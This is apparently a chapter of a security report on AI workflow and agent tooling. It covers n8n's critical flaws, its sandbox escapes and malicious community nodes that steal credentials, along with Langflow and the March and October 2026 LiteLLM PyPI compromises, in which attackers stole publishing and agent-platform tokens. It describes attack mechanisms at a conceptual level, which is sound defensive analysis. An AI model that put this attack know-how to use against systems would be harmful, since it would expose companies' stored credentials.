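The workflow tool n8n stores credentials for every system in a company's workflows, so one flaw can endanger all of them, whereas a carelessly built MCP server mainly endangers the systems it connects to, which may be only one. In January 2026, n8n disclosed a flaw with the maximum severity score of 10.0. Outsiders could exploit it without logging in, but only on servers with a particular setup. The first n8n flaw that the US government listed as exploited was a different one, which requires an account. Attackers have also published n8n add-ons that steal the credentials users give them.

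### How n8n stores and uses credentials

Vaghela of the security company SonicWall explains that each step in an n8n workflow is a node. The first node is a trigger, which starts the workflow on a schedule or when something happens. According to Upwind's *CVE-2026-21858*, workflows commonly start with a webhook, a web address where other software can send data. Companies often have to leave webhooks and forms open to outsiders, even if the n8n editor requires a login.

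Suppose the wholesaler rebuilds its invoice process in n8n. Suppliers upload their invoices through a web form, and each upload starts the workflow. The next node sends the invoice to a language model, another posts the result to the accounting system, and the last returns a stamped copy to the supplier. The n8n server needs credentials for the model and the accounting system. It may already hold credentials for the payroll service and the web shop, because other departments have built workflows on it.

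*n8mare on auth street* (Raj and Plate, 2026), a report for the security company Endor Labs, describes how n8n handles these credentials. When a user saves one, n8n encrypts it, stores it in a database on the server and puts only a reference to it in the workflow. When the workflow runs, n8n decrypts the credential with its master key and passes it to the node in readable form. Because workflows run unattended, the server needs constant access to that key, so someone who controls the server can decrypt every stored credential.

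Control of the server thus usually gives an attacker access to every connected account, but only with the rights that the company gave each credential. If the wholesaler's accounting credential can only create entries, a thief can't use it to change bank details. Cyera, the data security company that found the January flaw, therefore slightly overstated the danger when it described a compromised server as "handing attackers the keys to everything" (Infosecurity Magazine's *Maximum Severity “Ni8mare” Bug Lets Hackers Hijack n8n Servers*). Cleanup is laborious because reinstalling n8n doesn't invalidate the stolen credentials, so the company running n8n has to replace each one at the service that issued it.

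### CVE-2026-21858: a form that trusted the declared type

A program that submits a web form also declares what type of content it is sending. If the declared type was a file upload, n8n used a special parser that saved the file in a temporary location and recorded that location. For every other type, it used an ordinary parser. The code behind n8n's forms then looked up the file's location without checking that a file had been uploaded. An outsider could therefore declare a different type and supply the location of a file already on the server, which n8n would treat as the uploaded one.

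That let outsiders read files and, in some configurations, could let them take control of the server. SiliconANGLE's *Cyera researchers detail critical ‘Ni8mare’ vulnerability allowing full takeover of n8n instances* (2026) reports that the readable files included n8n's database and encryption keys, which were enough to forge an administrator's login. An administrator can create workflows, and a second flaw let workflows run commands on the server.

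Cyera reported the flaw on November 9, 2025. Its researcher Dor Attias told CyberScoop (*Researchers rush to warn defenders of max-severity defect in n8n*) that n8n acknowledged it and began work the next day. Version 1.121.0, released on November 18, fixed it. MITRE's official record, *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026), appeared on January 7 and lists as affected every version from 1.65.0 up to but not including 1.121.0.

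In its January statement, n8n (2026) said it left the seven-week gap so that customers could update before attackers learned of the flaw. This helped companies that install every update, but not those that wait for a security notice, because Cyera and an independent researcher, Valentin Lobstein, both published working demonstrations on the day of the disclosure. The code changes behind each n8n release are also public, so a skilled attacker could have found the flaw in November by studying the fix, though nobody has reported that this happened.

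### Which servers were open to it

Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) is a little too narrow in stressing that an attack needs a custom web form that accepts file uploads without checking their type. In a later post under n8n's *Security Advisory*, the company's staff wrote that forms without an upload field were also vulnerable.

The attacker also has to get the file's contents back. n8n's advisory describes one way, through a workflow whose last step returns a file to the person who filled in the form. *The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026), an analysis for the security testing company Horizon3.ai, describes another, through a chatbot that can read the files in a workflow. The wholesaler's form would have met both conditions for the attack, because suppliers can open it without logging in and it sends them a stamped copy. If it only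 showed a thank-you message, an attacker could have brought a server file into the workflow but probably not seen it.

The score of 10.0 ignores how rare this combination is. The rules of CVSS tell scorers to assume that the vulnerable setup is present, so the score describes the danger to a server like the wholesaler's and not to the average one. Cyera's estimate that the flaw affected about 100,000 servers has a similar limitation. Several organizations made their own counts in January:

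| Source | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyera | About 100,000 | Servers potentially exposed |
| Shadowserver | Over 105,000 of more than 230,000, later about 59,500 | Instances considered vulnerable |
| Censys | 26,512 | Exposed hosts with a version below 1.121.0 |
| Horizon3.ai | Over 70,000, of which 76 had the chat component | n8n instances found in a search engine for internet-connected devices |

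The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that scans the internet, made its first count on the Friday after publication, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That count supports Cyera's figure as a rough number of outdated servers. Censys, a company that also scans the internet, counted only a quarter as many. Scanners recognize software in different ways, and some may count a machine several times if it has several addresses. None of these counts shows how many servers had a suitable form.

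King found no exploitable server among Horizon3.ai's customers, including those running vulnerable versions. This is useful evidence, but companies that pay for security testing are probably more careful than most. His figure of 76 is too low an estimate of vulnerable servers because it covers only one way of getting the file back. A search engine may also miss chat pages at addresses it never visits. The true number was probably far below 100,000, but nobody has measured it.

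Armis (2026), another security company, argues that most organizations run n8n on an internal network, which an attacker must first get into before exploiting the flaw. There are many exceptions, since Shadowserver found 230,000 instances online. An internal server is also a good next target for an attacker who has already taken over an employee's laptop.

There was little evidence of attacks in January. On January 8, the US agency CISA recorded no exploitation. Upwind's chief executive told CyberScoop that traffic to customers' n8n servers had risen, but he attributed this to curiosity from attackers and researchers. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n (CVE-2026-21858) affects Hosts in Bangladesh* reports exploit attempts against some of 35 exposed addresses in the country but describes no successful ones.

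The instruction to update to 1.121.0 was incomplete. That version fixed the flaw that let outsiders in but still contained CVE-2025-68613, the second flaw in Lobstein's demonstration, according to the version ranges in NVD's *CVE-2025-68613*. Rapid7 also misprints the upper limit for that second flaw as 1.20.4 instead of 1.120.4, so a company running version 1.119 might conclude that it was safe. For anyone who couldn't update, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) passed on n8n's suggestion to restrict or disable public forms and webhooks, which would have stopped the wholesaler's suppliers from sending invoices.

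### Repeated escapes from n8n's sandboxes

CVE-2025-68613 is one of the flaws that an attacker needs an n8n account to exploit. Users can put short pieces of code, called expressions, into a workflow, for example to pick out the sender's address from an email. This code is supposed to have access to the workflow's data but not to the server n8n runs on. The flaw let anyone with permission to edit a workflow run commands on the server with all of n8n's rights.

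This boundary matters most in a company where many people share one server. A marketing assistant at the wholesaler may need to edit the newsletter workflow but should not have access to the payroll credential. If the assistant's code can escape from the sandbox, it can reach the database and the key, and through them every credential on the server.

n8n fixed the flaw in December 2025, but researchers kept finding other ways out. The table shows some of the flaws from the following months. Users need an account to exploit any of them.

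| Disclosed | Flaw | What failed | Score | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | CVE-2025-68613 | Expression sandbox | 9.9 | 1.120.4, 1.121.1, 1.122.0 |
| December 2025 | CVE-2025-68668 | Sandbox for Python code | 9.9 | 2.0.0 |
| January 2026 | CVE-2026-21877 | Limits on writing files | 9.9 | 1.121.3 |
| February 2026 | CVE-2026-25049 | The December fix for expressions | Critical | 1.123.17, 2.5.2 |
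| March 2026 | CVE-2026-27577 | Expression sandbox | 9.4 | February releases |
| May 2026 | CVE-2026-44791 | An earlier fix to the node for XML data | 9.4 | 1.123.43, 2.20.7, 2.22.1 |
| July 2026 | No CVE number as of July 27 | Expression sandbox | 8.7 | 2.31.5, 2.32.1 |

Two of these flaws bypassed earlier fixes. Field Effect reports that CVE-2026-25049 got around the checks n8n had added for CVE-2025-68613, and that a working demonstration was public a day before the advisory. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in n8n Platform* (2026) warned in May that servers with the earlier XML fix might still be vulnerable. The alert also described four more flaws, each with a score of 9.4.

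The July case suggests why the repairs didn't last. To contain an expression, n8n rewrites the code so that every name in it refers to the workflow's data and not to the server's own functions. The rewriter has to handle every way of referring to something in JavaScript, which is a large language. Researchers at Security Joes tested the February fix and found a form of function that the rewriter missed. They combined it with a second gap and reported the flaw on July 15, and n8n released a fix a week later (The Hacker News (2026)). As with the package installer in AWS's software kit, each repair closed a known gap but kept a method that fails if the developers miss a single case.

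n8n's temporary advice for people who can't update is to let only fully trusted users edit workflows. This is also sensible for people who do update. Given the record, a company should assume that anyone who can edit a workflow may be able to reach every credential on that server. The wholesaler could run one server for accounting and payroll and a second one for marketing, each with its own credentials and key.

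Requiring an account is also a weaker barrier than it sounds. An attacker could steal a password or, on a server with the January flaw, forge a login. The Hacker News (2026) describes a February flaw, CVE-2026-25054, that let one user plant a script in a workflow and take over the account of a colleague who opened it. In August, *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reported further flaws, including CVE-2026-77068, some of which ordinary members could exploit without special rights.

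### Flaws that attackers have used

On March 11, 2026, CISA added CVE-2025-68613 to its catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. It was the first n8n flaw in the catalog, and federal agencies had until March 25 to fix it (The Hacker News, 2026). CISA gave no details of the attacks. MITRE's *CVE-2025-68613* links to a February report from the internet company Akamai about Zerobot, malware that targets n8n. That report may be the evidence behind the listing. CIRCL's copy of the catalog entry (2026) lists use by ransomware groups as unknown.

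Shadowserver still counted more than 24,700 unpatched servers online in early February, about six weeks after the fix. A company that trusted its own staff and so fixed only flaws that outsiders could exploit would have skipped the first n8n flaw that CISA confirmed attackers were using.

In early December 2026, VulnCheck, a company that keeps its own list of exploited flaws, added a second n8n flaw that CISA had not listed. According to *Exploited vulnerability* (Torres, 2026), CVE-2026-72772 affects an optional feature that lets users of another application log in to n8n automatically. n8n matched users to accounts by email address without checking that the address had been verified, so an attacker who obtained a suitable login token could take over somebody else's account. The page lists no verified fix, but its description limits the flaw to versions before 2.31.5 and 2.32.1, so companies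 that installed the July updates should be safe.

Many self-hosted n8n servers have not been updated. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) summarizes a Censys study that found 113,926 n8n servers on the public internet. Censys could read the version on 89% of them, and 76% of those had at least one critical flaw from between December 2025 and May 2026. The median server was 103 releases, or about four months, behind. These figures show how slowly fixes reach self-hosted servers. They don't show that a stranger could break in, because they come from version numbers and many of the flaws require an account.

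Part of the explanation may be the number of flaws, since n8n had more than 80 disclosed in about nine months. Another Canadian government bulletin followed in mid-November, according to K-Pulse 360's *Bulletin de sécurité n8n AV26-1160 alerte* (2026). The high count may also mean that more people are looking for flaws, and n8n runs a program that invites such reports. Either way, a company that hosts n8n itself needs someone who can install updates every few weeks.

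Servers running n8n 1.x have to move to version 2, because the July advisory lists no fixed 1.x release. The Canadian alert gave early March 2026 as the end of support for 1.x, though n8n still patched that line in May.

### Community nodes run with the server's access

Users can extend n8n with community nodes, which are packages that anyone can publish on npm. Raj and Plate found that n8n does not isolate a community node's code from its own, so the node's author can use it to read files and settings on the server, open network connections and receive decrypted credentials while a workflow runs.

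In January 2026, Raj and Plate reported a malicious n8n node that posed as a Google Ads connector. Its npm name was a string of random letters, but n8n's editor listed it as "Google Ads" among the genuine integrations. The node showed a normal-looking form for the user's Google credentials, which n8n encrypted and stored as usual. When the workflow ran, the node retrieved the credentials through n8n's standard function and sent them to the attacker's server. Every node that connects to an outside service has to get its credentials this way, so the attack didn't exploit a flaw in n8n.

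Raj and Plate write that a single node gave attackers a gateway to everything a victim had connected. The code they describe stole only the Google Ads credentials the user had entered for that node and some details of the machine. Their warning is still justified, because attackers could also use a node with access to the server's files and settings to target the database and the master key.

The eight malicious packages listed by The Hacker News (2026) had about 28,000 downloads in total. This is a poor measure of the number of victims, because automated downloads of new versions may account for much of it. The most downloaded package had 8,385 downloads, but only 80 in the week that Endor Labs measured, and its author had published 77 versions of it.

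Scanning was unreliable in this case. The Hacker News used a ReversingLabs scanner to check four more packages from the same publishers. The scanner found no problem in one that Endor Labs then confirmed as malicious, and it flagged another that Endor Labs judged harmless. Signs a person could see were more useful. The Google Ads package had a meaningless name, no proper description and dozens of versions in a short time.

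The Hacker News cites n8n's standing warning that community nodes may run malicious actions on the server, but quotes no direct reply from the company to the Endor Labs report. n8n advises companies that host it themselves to turn community nodes off with a setting. That is a good default for the wholesaler, whose workflow needs only common connections, but it is less practical for a company whose industry software has no official node. Such a company could read a community node's code before installing it and run it on a separate server with few credentials.

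Attackers have kept publishing such packages. OSV's *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-api-finder (npm)* (2026) describes one from July that gave its author remote control of the machine as soon as n8n loaded it, before any workflow had run. OffSeq's *Malicious code in n8n-nodes-moonlet-helpers (npm)* (2026) records another from September. GCVE's *n8n Vulnerable to Command Injection in Community Package Installation* (2026) describes a flaw in the installation mechanism itself, CVE-2026-21893, which could turn a request to install a package into a command on the server.

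### Self-hosted n8n and n8n Cloud

Companies can run n8n on their own machines or rent it from the vendor as n8n Cloud. The difference affects each field of the security profile:

| Field | Self-hosted | n8n Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company chooses who may log in and which system account n8n runs under | The company chooses only who may log in |
| Permissions | The company limits the stored credentials and the server's own rights | The company limits the stored credentials |
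| Network egress | The company can filter traffic, but the server may be able to reach internal systems | n8n controls the network, which is separate from the company's |
| Stored data | The credentials and the key are on the company's machine | n8n holds both |
| Dependencies | The company can allow or disable community nodes and individual built-in nodes | The company depends on the options that n8n offers |
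| Logging | The company can watch the server's processes and connections | The company can see its workflows but not the server underneath |
| Who patches | The company | n8n, or the customer by starting an update |

The last row is less favorable to n8n Cloud than customers might expect. When a user asked whether n8n always installs security fixes on Cloud, a staff member answered, "Usually you need to update yourself." n8n did upgrade all affected Cloud servers for CVE-2026-21858, but its statement is inconsistent about when. n8n wrote in one passage that Cloud servers "have already been automatically upgraded" and in another that Cloud customers would be upgraded within the next 12 hours. Some Cloud servers may therefore have run a vulnerable version until January, although the fix had existed since November.

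Cloud customers may also lack information. n8n's July advisory doesn't mention whether the sandbox escape affected Cloud. Microsoft Foundry users had the same problem and had to ask Microsoft what a flaw had exposed.

A company that hosts n8n itself has more ways to respond to security problems. After the July flaw, The Hacker News advised administrators to look for command shells started by the n8n process, a check that requires access to the machine. In May, administrators who couldn't update could switch off the affected nodes. This was easy for the XML node, but many workflows would stop without the node that sends web requests. A firewall that permits connections only to known services could have stopped the fake Google Ads node from reaching its author's server.

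These advantages help only if someone uses them. For the wholesaler, which has a few developers and no security team, n8n Cloud is probably the safer choice, as long as someone checks for updates there too. A company that already monitors its servers and strictly limits outgoing traffic can reasonably choose to host n8n itself.

### Langflow and Flowise

Langflow, one of the tools in which OX Security found a way to run commands, shows the same pattern in a worse form, because several of its flaws require no login. Censys (2026) counted 18 CVEs for it between 2024 and 2026, four of them in CISA's catalog of exploited flaws, while the number of Langflow servers on the public internet grew by 169% in nine months. By September, attackers were exploiting another flaw that requires no login, CVE-2026-0768 (Arghire, *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, 2026). In November,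 version 1.13.0 fixed two more (The Hacker News, *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers*, 2026). There is less evidence on Flowise. OX Security got past its list of permitted commands, much as researchers got past n8n's sandbox repairs, but that is a single case. LevelBlue, a security services company, attributes such flaws to the combination of powerful ways to run code and broad access to other systems, which also makes workflow tools useful. Products that weren't built for AI have the problem too. Attackers have exploited a critical flaw in Node-RED, an older workflow tool, to try to install remote-control programs on its servers (Arghire, *Critical Node-RED Flaw Exploited in Attacks*, 2026).

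## The LiteLLM compromise: how one poisoned tool reached many agents

LiteLLM is an open-source Python package that lets a program use language models from many providers through a single interface. On March 24, 2026, attackers published two versions of it that stole passwords and access keys from the machines they ran on. The attackers had obtained a publishing credential from LiteLLM's build system through Trivy, a security scanner that they had poisoned five days earlier. With that credential, they did not need a flaw in LiteLLM itself, unlike the attackers who went after n8n. In October, an unidentified attacker published a third malicious version through the release process that LiteLLM had rebuilt after the March attack.

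### How LiteLLM ends up inside an agent

Every model provider expects requests in its own format. LiteLLM translates between them, so a developer can switch models by changing the model's name. It can also run as a proxy, a central server that all of a company's programs use to reach their models. Such a proxy holds the access keys for every provider the company pays.

Many makers of agent frameworks build on LiteLLM to support every popular model without writing a connector for each. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* (2026) lists CrewAI, DSPy, Browser-Use, MLflow and OpenHands among the tools that depend on it. Suppose the wholesaler's developers rebuild the invoice agent with CrewAI. LiteLLM is installed as a transitive dependency, so they may never request it themselves, but its code runs with the agent's permissions and can read the mailbox password and the accounting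 token.

FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, an analysis by the AI company whose engineer discovered the March attack, found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a dependency. Of these, 88% accepted the malicious versions. Most set only a minimum version. Library authors have good reason not to require an exact version, because two libraries that require different exact versions of LiteLLM can't be installed together. But leaving the version open means that the newest release reaches everyone downstream at once. The count of 2,337 excludes packages that depend on LiteLLM only through another package.

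LiteLLM is still widely used. Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) reported about 97 million downloads a month in March, and pepy.tech's *litellm* (2026) shows 114 million for the 30 days to December 5. Automated builds inflate both figures.

### From a poisoned scanner to two poisoned releases

Trivy, made by Aqua Security, checks software for known flaws. On March 19 a group called TeamPCP used one of Aqua's service accounts to publish a malicious version, 0.69.4. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026), the group also changed 75 of the 76 version tags of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. A tag is a label that whoever controls the repository can move to different code, so projects that referred to trivy-action by tag received the malware without changing anything. Projects that used a commit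 hash instead kept the old code.

LiteLLM ran Trivy automatically whenever it built its own software. Its chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, blame three weaknesses in that build system:

- The build fetched whatever version of Trivy was current.
- All the steps of a build shared one environment, so the scanner could see what the publishing step used.
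- The credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries were long-lived and sat in that environment.

The poisoned Trivy scanner stole the key for publishing LiteLLM, which it didn't need to check the code. At 10:39 UTC on March 24, the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, followed by 1.82.8 at 10:52. Neither version had a matching release on LiteLLM's GitHub page, where the code stayed clean, so comparing the two sites would have exposed them.

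Trend Micro concludes that the attackers were collecting credentials from developers' tools in general, not specifically targeting AI. LiteLLM was valuable to them because the systems that run it hold so many credentials.

### What the malware took, and why uninstalling it was not enough

The malicious code in version 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy component, so developers who used that version just to call models were probably safe. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python executes every time it starts. Once that version was installed, the next Python program to run set off the theft, even if it didn't use LiteLLM.

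Both versions searched for cloud credentials, remote-login keys, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings files where developers keep secrets. They encrypted what they found and sent it to servers with innocent-looking names. The public advisory, which Schaumann (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, also describes a backdoor that let the attackers keep running commands on the machine.

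The attack was discovered because of a bug in the malware. Without the bug, the malicious package would probably have stayed up longer. Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, was using the Cursor editor to run an MCP server that depended on LiteLLM. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the startup file launched a new Python process, which triggered the file again, and this repeated until his machine ran out of memory. *My minute-by-minute response to the LiteLLM malware attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that McMahon traced the problem to LiteLLM and used Claude to confirm that the package was malicious and to find PyPI's security contact.

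The attackers also interfered with the response. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) noted at 13:03 UTC that hundreds of bots were flooding the public discussion on GitHub, and that the owner's account had closed the report as "not planned". Someone who checked there might have concluded that the report was a false alarm.

Uninstalling LiteLLM doesn't remove the backdoor or the attackers' copies of the keys. Datadog Security Labs advises companies to assume that an affected machine exposed every credential on it, and to look for signs of continued access. Gridinsoft's *LiteLLM Breach May Have Exposed 2,500+ Organizations* (2026) warns against replacing only the OpenAI key, a natural mistake because people associate the package with language models. The wholesaler would also have to replace the mailbox password, the accounting token and any cloud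 keys on the machine, then check what anyone had done with them.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the compromise did not affect customers of its hosted service, people who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier, people who installed LiteLLM from source on GitHub, or users of the official Docker image, which pinned its dependencies to specific versions. PyPI no longer offers the malicious versions, and LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, on March 30.

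### How long the malicious versions were available

Sources disagree on how long the poisoned LiteLLM package was available on PyPI. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, a figure press reports were still repeating in August, and FutureSearch says 46 minutes. Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON* (2026), a repost of Snyk's article, gives roughly three hours. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, when PyPI blocked further installations.

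PyPI's figure is more reliable because PyPI carried out the quarantine and has the logs, and other evidence supports its account. FutureSearch's figure of 46 minutes depends on a quarantine at 11:25 UTC. But in Integrity360's timeline, McMahon didn't discover the malware until 11:48, and FutureSearch says it was the first to report it. PyPI received its first report at about 11:58, 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, which fits well with a discovery at 11:48.

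The download counts also rule out the shorter figures. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions. Over 40 minutes, that would be about 3,000 a minute, but PyPI estimates that all versions of LiteLLM together normally get about 1,700. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, the rate is a little under 800 a minute, or somewhat less than half of normal traffic, which matches PyPI's estimate of the share of installations that simply take the newest version. FutureSearch's count of 46,996 downloads is too low as a total because it covers only the first 46 minutes.

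The error could lead a company checking old build logs to search only the first 40 minutes and miss almost three quarters of the period. LiteLLM instructs users to check everything until 16:00 UTC, by which time PyPI had deleted the files.

### How many organizations were affected

Nobody knows how many organizations the compromise affected. The figure in most headlines comes from CloudSEK, a threat intelligence company that in August 2026 obtained files the attackers had captured. The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) gives more than 2,100 in its headline but "more than 2,500" in its text, and notes that the totals "are not a victim count".

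CloudSEK also claims in its title that 434,000 build pipelines were exposed, which is almost certainly wrong. The company Hudson Rock examined an archive of 433,909 files, of which only 118,829 were data from build machines, linked to 2,488 business domains, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*. CloudSEK seems to have counted every file as a pipeline. Even 118,829 is too high, because each captured file corresponds roughly to a single run, according to the security testing company Qualysec (2026), and one pipeline can run many times.

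The count of organizations is more useful, though it could be too high or too low. CloudSEK attributes the files to the whole campaign, which also passed through Trivy and other packages, so some of these organizations may never have installed LiteLLM. A company's domain might also appear because one of its suppliers held a password for it. The count could be too low if the collection is incomplete. Any company that is on the list or installed one of the compromised versions has good reason to search its logs. Comparitech gave an early figure of 500,000 stolen credentials without explaining who counted them.

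### The odds for a system that always takes the newest version

If a system installs the newest LiteLLM once a day at a random time, its chance of getting a malicious release is the number of minutes that release was available divided by the 1,440 minutes in a day. For 40 minutes, that is 2.8%. A company with many projects has many chances to install the release, so the table also shows the chance that at least one of 20 independent installations a day gets it.

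| Time available | One installation a day | Twenty installations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | 2.8% | 43% |
| 2 hours 32 minutes | 10.6% | 89% |
| 3 hours | 12.5% | 93% |

Real installations don't happen at random times. A job that always runs at 05:00 UTC would have missed the March release, while teams in Europe were at work when it appeared. Builds within one company also tend to cluster in office hours, so the 20 installations are less independent than the table assumes.

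With a release delay, which PyPI calls a "dependency cooldown", the installer ignores any release younger than a set age. PyPI uses three days in its examples, but even one day would have reduced every number in the table to zero, because PyPI withdrew the compromised versions in less time than that.

As with postmark-mcp, the delay helps only if somebody finds the problem before it ends. McMahon found the malware because his machine had installed it, and if everybody waited three days, such accidental discoveries would come three days later. Security researchers could still find malware during the delay, because they regularly scan new PyPI packages without depending on them.

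The delay also holds back fixes for real flaws. PyPI recommends combining it with a scanner for known flaws, and says that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default. Waiting may be getting riskier. LiteLLM (2026) argued in October that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to work out an attack immediately, before users have had time to upgrade. It has since opened a private registry that distributes the most severe fixes before they become public. If a company without access to the registry waits three days to install such a fix, attackers have those three days to study the patch.

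For the wholesaler, waiting three days before installing new releases, with exceptions for published security flaws, is a good tradeoff. Without the delay, its daily build had about a one in ten chance of installing the poisoned version on March 24, which could have exposed every credential on the machine.

### What a lock file fixes

A lock file lists every package that a program installs, including transitive dependencies, with an exact version and hash for each. Developers generate it with a tool and keep it with their code. Later installations use the listed versions even if newer ones exist, and the installer rejects any file that doesn't match its hash. PyPI warns that the common command "pip freeze" doesn't produce a proper lock file, because it records versions without hashes.

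LiteLLM's Docker image was safe in March because its dependencies had fixed versions. FutureSearch found that downloads of the safe versions came disproportionately through uv, a newer installer whose users often have lock files, while most downloads of the malicious versions came through the older pip.

A matching hash shows only that a file has not changed since the hash was recorded. If the wholesaler's developers had regenerated their lock file at noon UTC on March 24, it would have recorded the hash of the malicious version, and every later installation would have requested that file. Lock files therefore work best with a release delay that applies whenever somebody updates the lock file.

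Installing a library also doesn't give you its developers' lock file. If CrewAI's developers have one, it protects the machines on which they build and test CrewAI. The wholesaler installs CrewAI from PyPI, where the package lists only the range of versions it accepts for each dependency, so the wholesaler has to make its own lock file.

Software pinned to one version doesn't get later security fixes. After the March attack, LiteLLM told users to pin the software to a safe version such as 1.82.6. That version had none of the malware, but it contained CVE-2026-42208, a flaw in how the proxy checks access keys, which LiteLLM fixed in 1.83.7. Anyone who followed the advice and kept running the proxy on 1.82.6 remained exposed to that flaw. LiteLLM now tells users to install at least 1.84.0 because of another flaw that lets attackers bypass the proxy's login. Yet in the quarter before December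 5, 2026, the older 1.83.10 was the second most downloaded version, with 8.9 million downloads according to pepy.tech.

### Corelight's pinned servers that kept changing

Some teams pin one package and believe they have pinned all their dependencies. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes an example that James Lagermann of Corelight, a network security company, found in his own lab. An MCP server on an administrator's workstation was pinned to one exact release. Over five weeks, with no change to its configuration, it ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, and 23 of its 69 packages changed version, including the encryption package and the MCP software development kit itself.

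The cause was the launcher, uvx, which downloads a Python package and runs it in one step. It installed the specified version of the server but ignored the developers' lock file, so each time it rebuilt the server's environment, it installed the versions of the other packages that were then current on PyPI. Most launches reused a stored copy, but uvx had still made 19 builds, about one every two days. If that server had depended on LiteLLM, the chance of a rebuild during the March attack would have been about 6%.

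The consequences could be serious on such a machine, because its MCP servers made more than 1,600 connections a week to 11 management systems, including the company's firewall.

Corelight then reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendors' catalogs and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation would fetch packages from a public registry at every launch, or at every installation or image build. Kraishan's scan found an unpinned dependency in only about 3% of registry servers. Corelight's share is probably much higher because it looked at how people install a server, not just at patterns in the code. Its sample is small and wasn't random. Lagermann says every administrator he has asked had at least one such server, which is anecdotal, but the mechanism is simple enough that the problem is likely to be common.

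He also tested the remedy, which is to freeze the packages. Corelight installed five servers once from lock files with hashes, turned off update checks and started them without the launcher. Over two weeks it started them 457 times, and the installed packages always matched the original list. Frozen packages become outdated, and one server had 40 that were older than those the launcher would have fetched that day. Lagermann has the servers he maintains checked for known flaws every night and updates them the next morning if the check finds one. The wholesaler could freeze its mailbox program the same way, but someone would need to read the results of the nightly check.

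### Trusted publishing, and the October release it did not stop

Besides the lock files and delays that protect people who install packages, a project can use trusted publishing to protect the account that uploads them. The project tells PyPI which build process may publish its package, and PyPI issues that process a short-lived token for each release. The build system then has no permanent publishing key for a poisoned scanner to steal.

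FutureSearch wrote that this would have prevented the March attack. It would at least have blocked the route the attackers took, but LiteLLM would first have had to move its publishing off CircleCI, a build service that PyPI doesn't list as supporting the method. After March, LiteLLM made the change, separated its build steps and began signing its container images.

On October 21, that improved process published malware. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, reconstructs what happened:

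1. On May 27, somebody at LiteLLM accidentally put a master key in a public repository. The company removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it.
2. The key opened an experimental platform on which AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. On October 10, the attacker used it to get in and took the GitHub token that the agents worked with.
3. That token belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization and gave control over every repository. The attacker used it to collect more secrets, including the tokens of two engineers.
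4. The attacker pointed the release system at malicious code, then used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it.
5. LiteLLM's own system built and signed version 1.107.0, which appeared on PyPI and in the container registries at about 11:40 UTC.

Trusted publishing correctly verified that the release came from the right build process, but the attacker controlled that process. PyPI also lets users see whether a release came through a project's usual workflow. That check could have exposed the March versions, which the attackers uploaded directly, but not the October one.

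The most damaging mistake was in the agent platform. Agents that only propose code changes need very few rights, but LiteLLM had given them the credentials of its most powerful account. The permissions field in a security profile is meant to catch this mistake. Approval normally required an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this safeguard that week to speed up releases. Wang thinks the attacker could have switched the safeguard off anyway with the owner's token, which is plausible, although someone might have noticed that sooner.

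PyPI blocked the release by 13:23 UTC, and LiteLLM removed the container images an hour later. A system that installed the newest version once a day at a random time had about a 7% chance of getting the malicious release from PyPI. Waiting a day before installing new releases would again have avoided it. Unlike in March, switching to the official Docker image offered no protection in October, because the latest image also contained the malware.

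*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach, so replacing keys the next day was too late. No organization had publicly confirmed a breach by October 26. Australian police have charged two men as alleged members of TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

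In November LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with signatures tied to the build process. Attackers can no longer steal the key, but one who controls the build process, as happened in October, could still get a valid signature.

Trusted publishing can also have flaws. According to Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, npm's trusted publishing identified a project's repository by its name instead of its permanent number. Someone who took over an old repository name could presumably have published malware as the genuine project without stealing anything. Li and Gao found the same weakness in MCP registries with abandoned GitHub names. Bloom Security, which discovered the npm flaw, counted more than 1,500 vulnerable packages with over 10 million downloads between them. GitHub fixed the flaw on October 2, almost four months after Bloom reported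 it.

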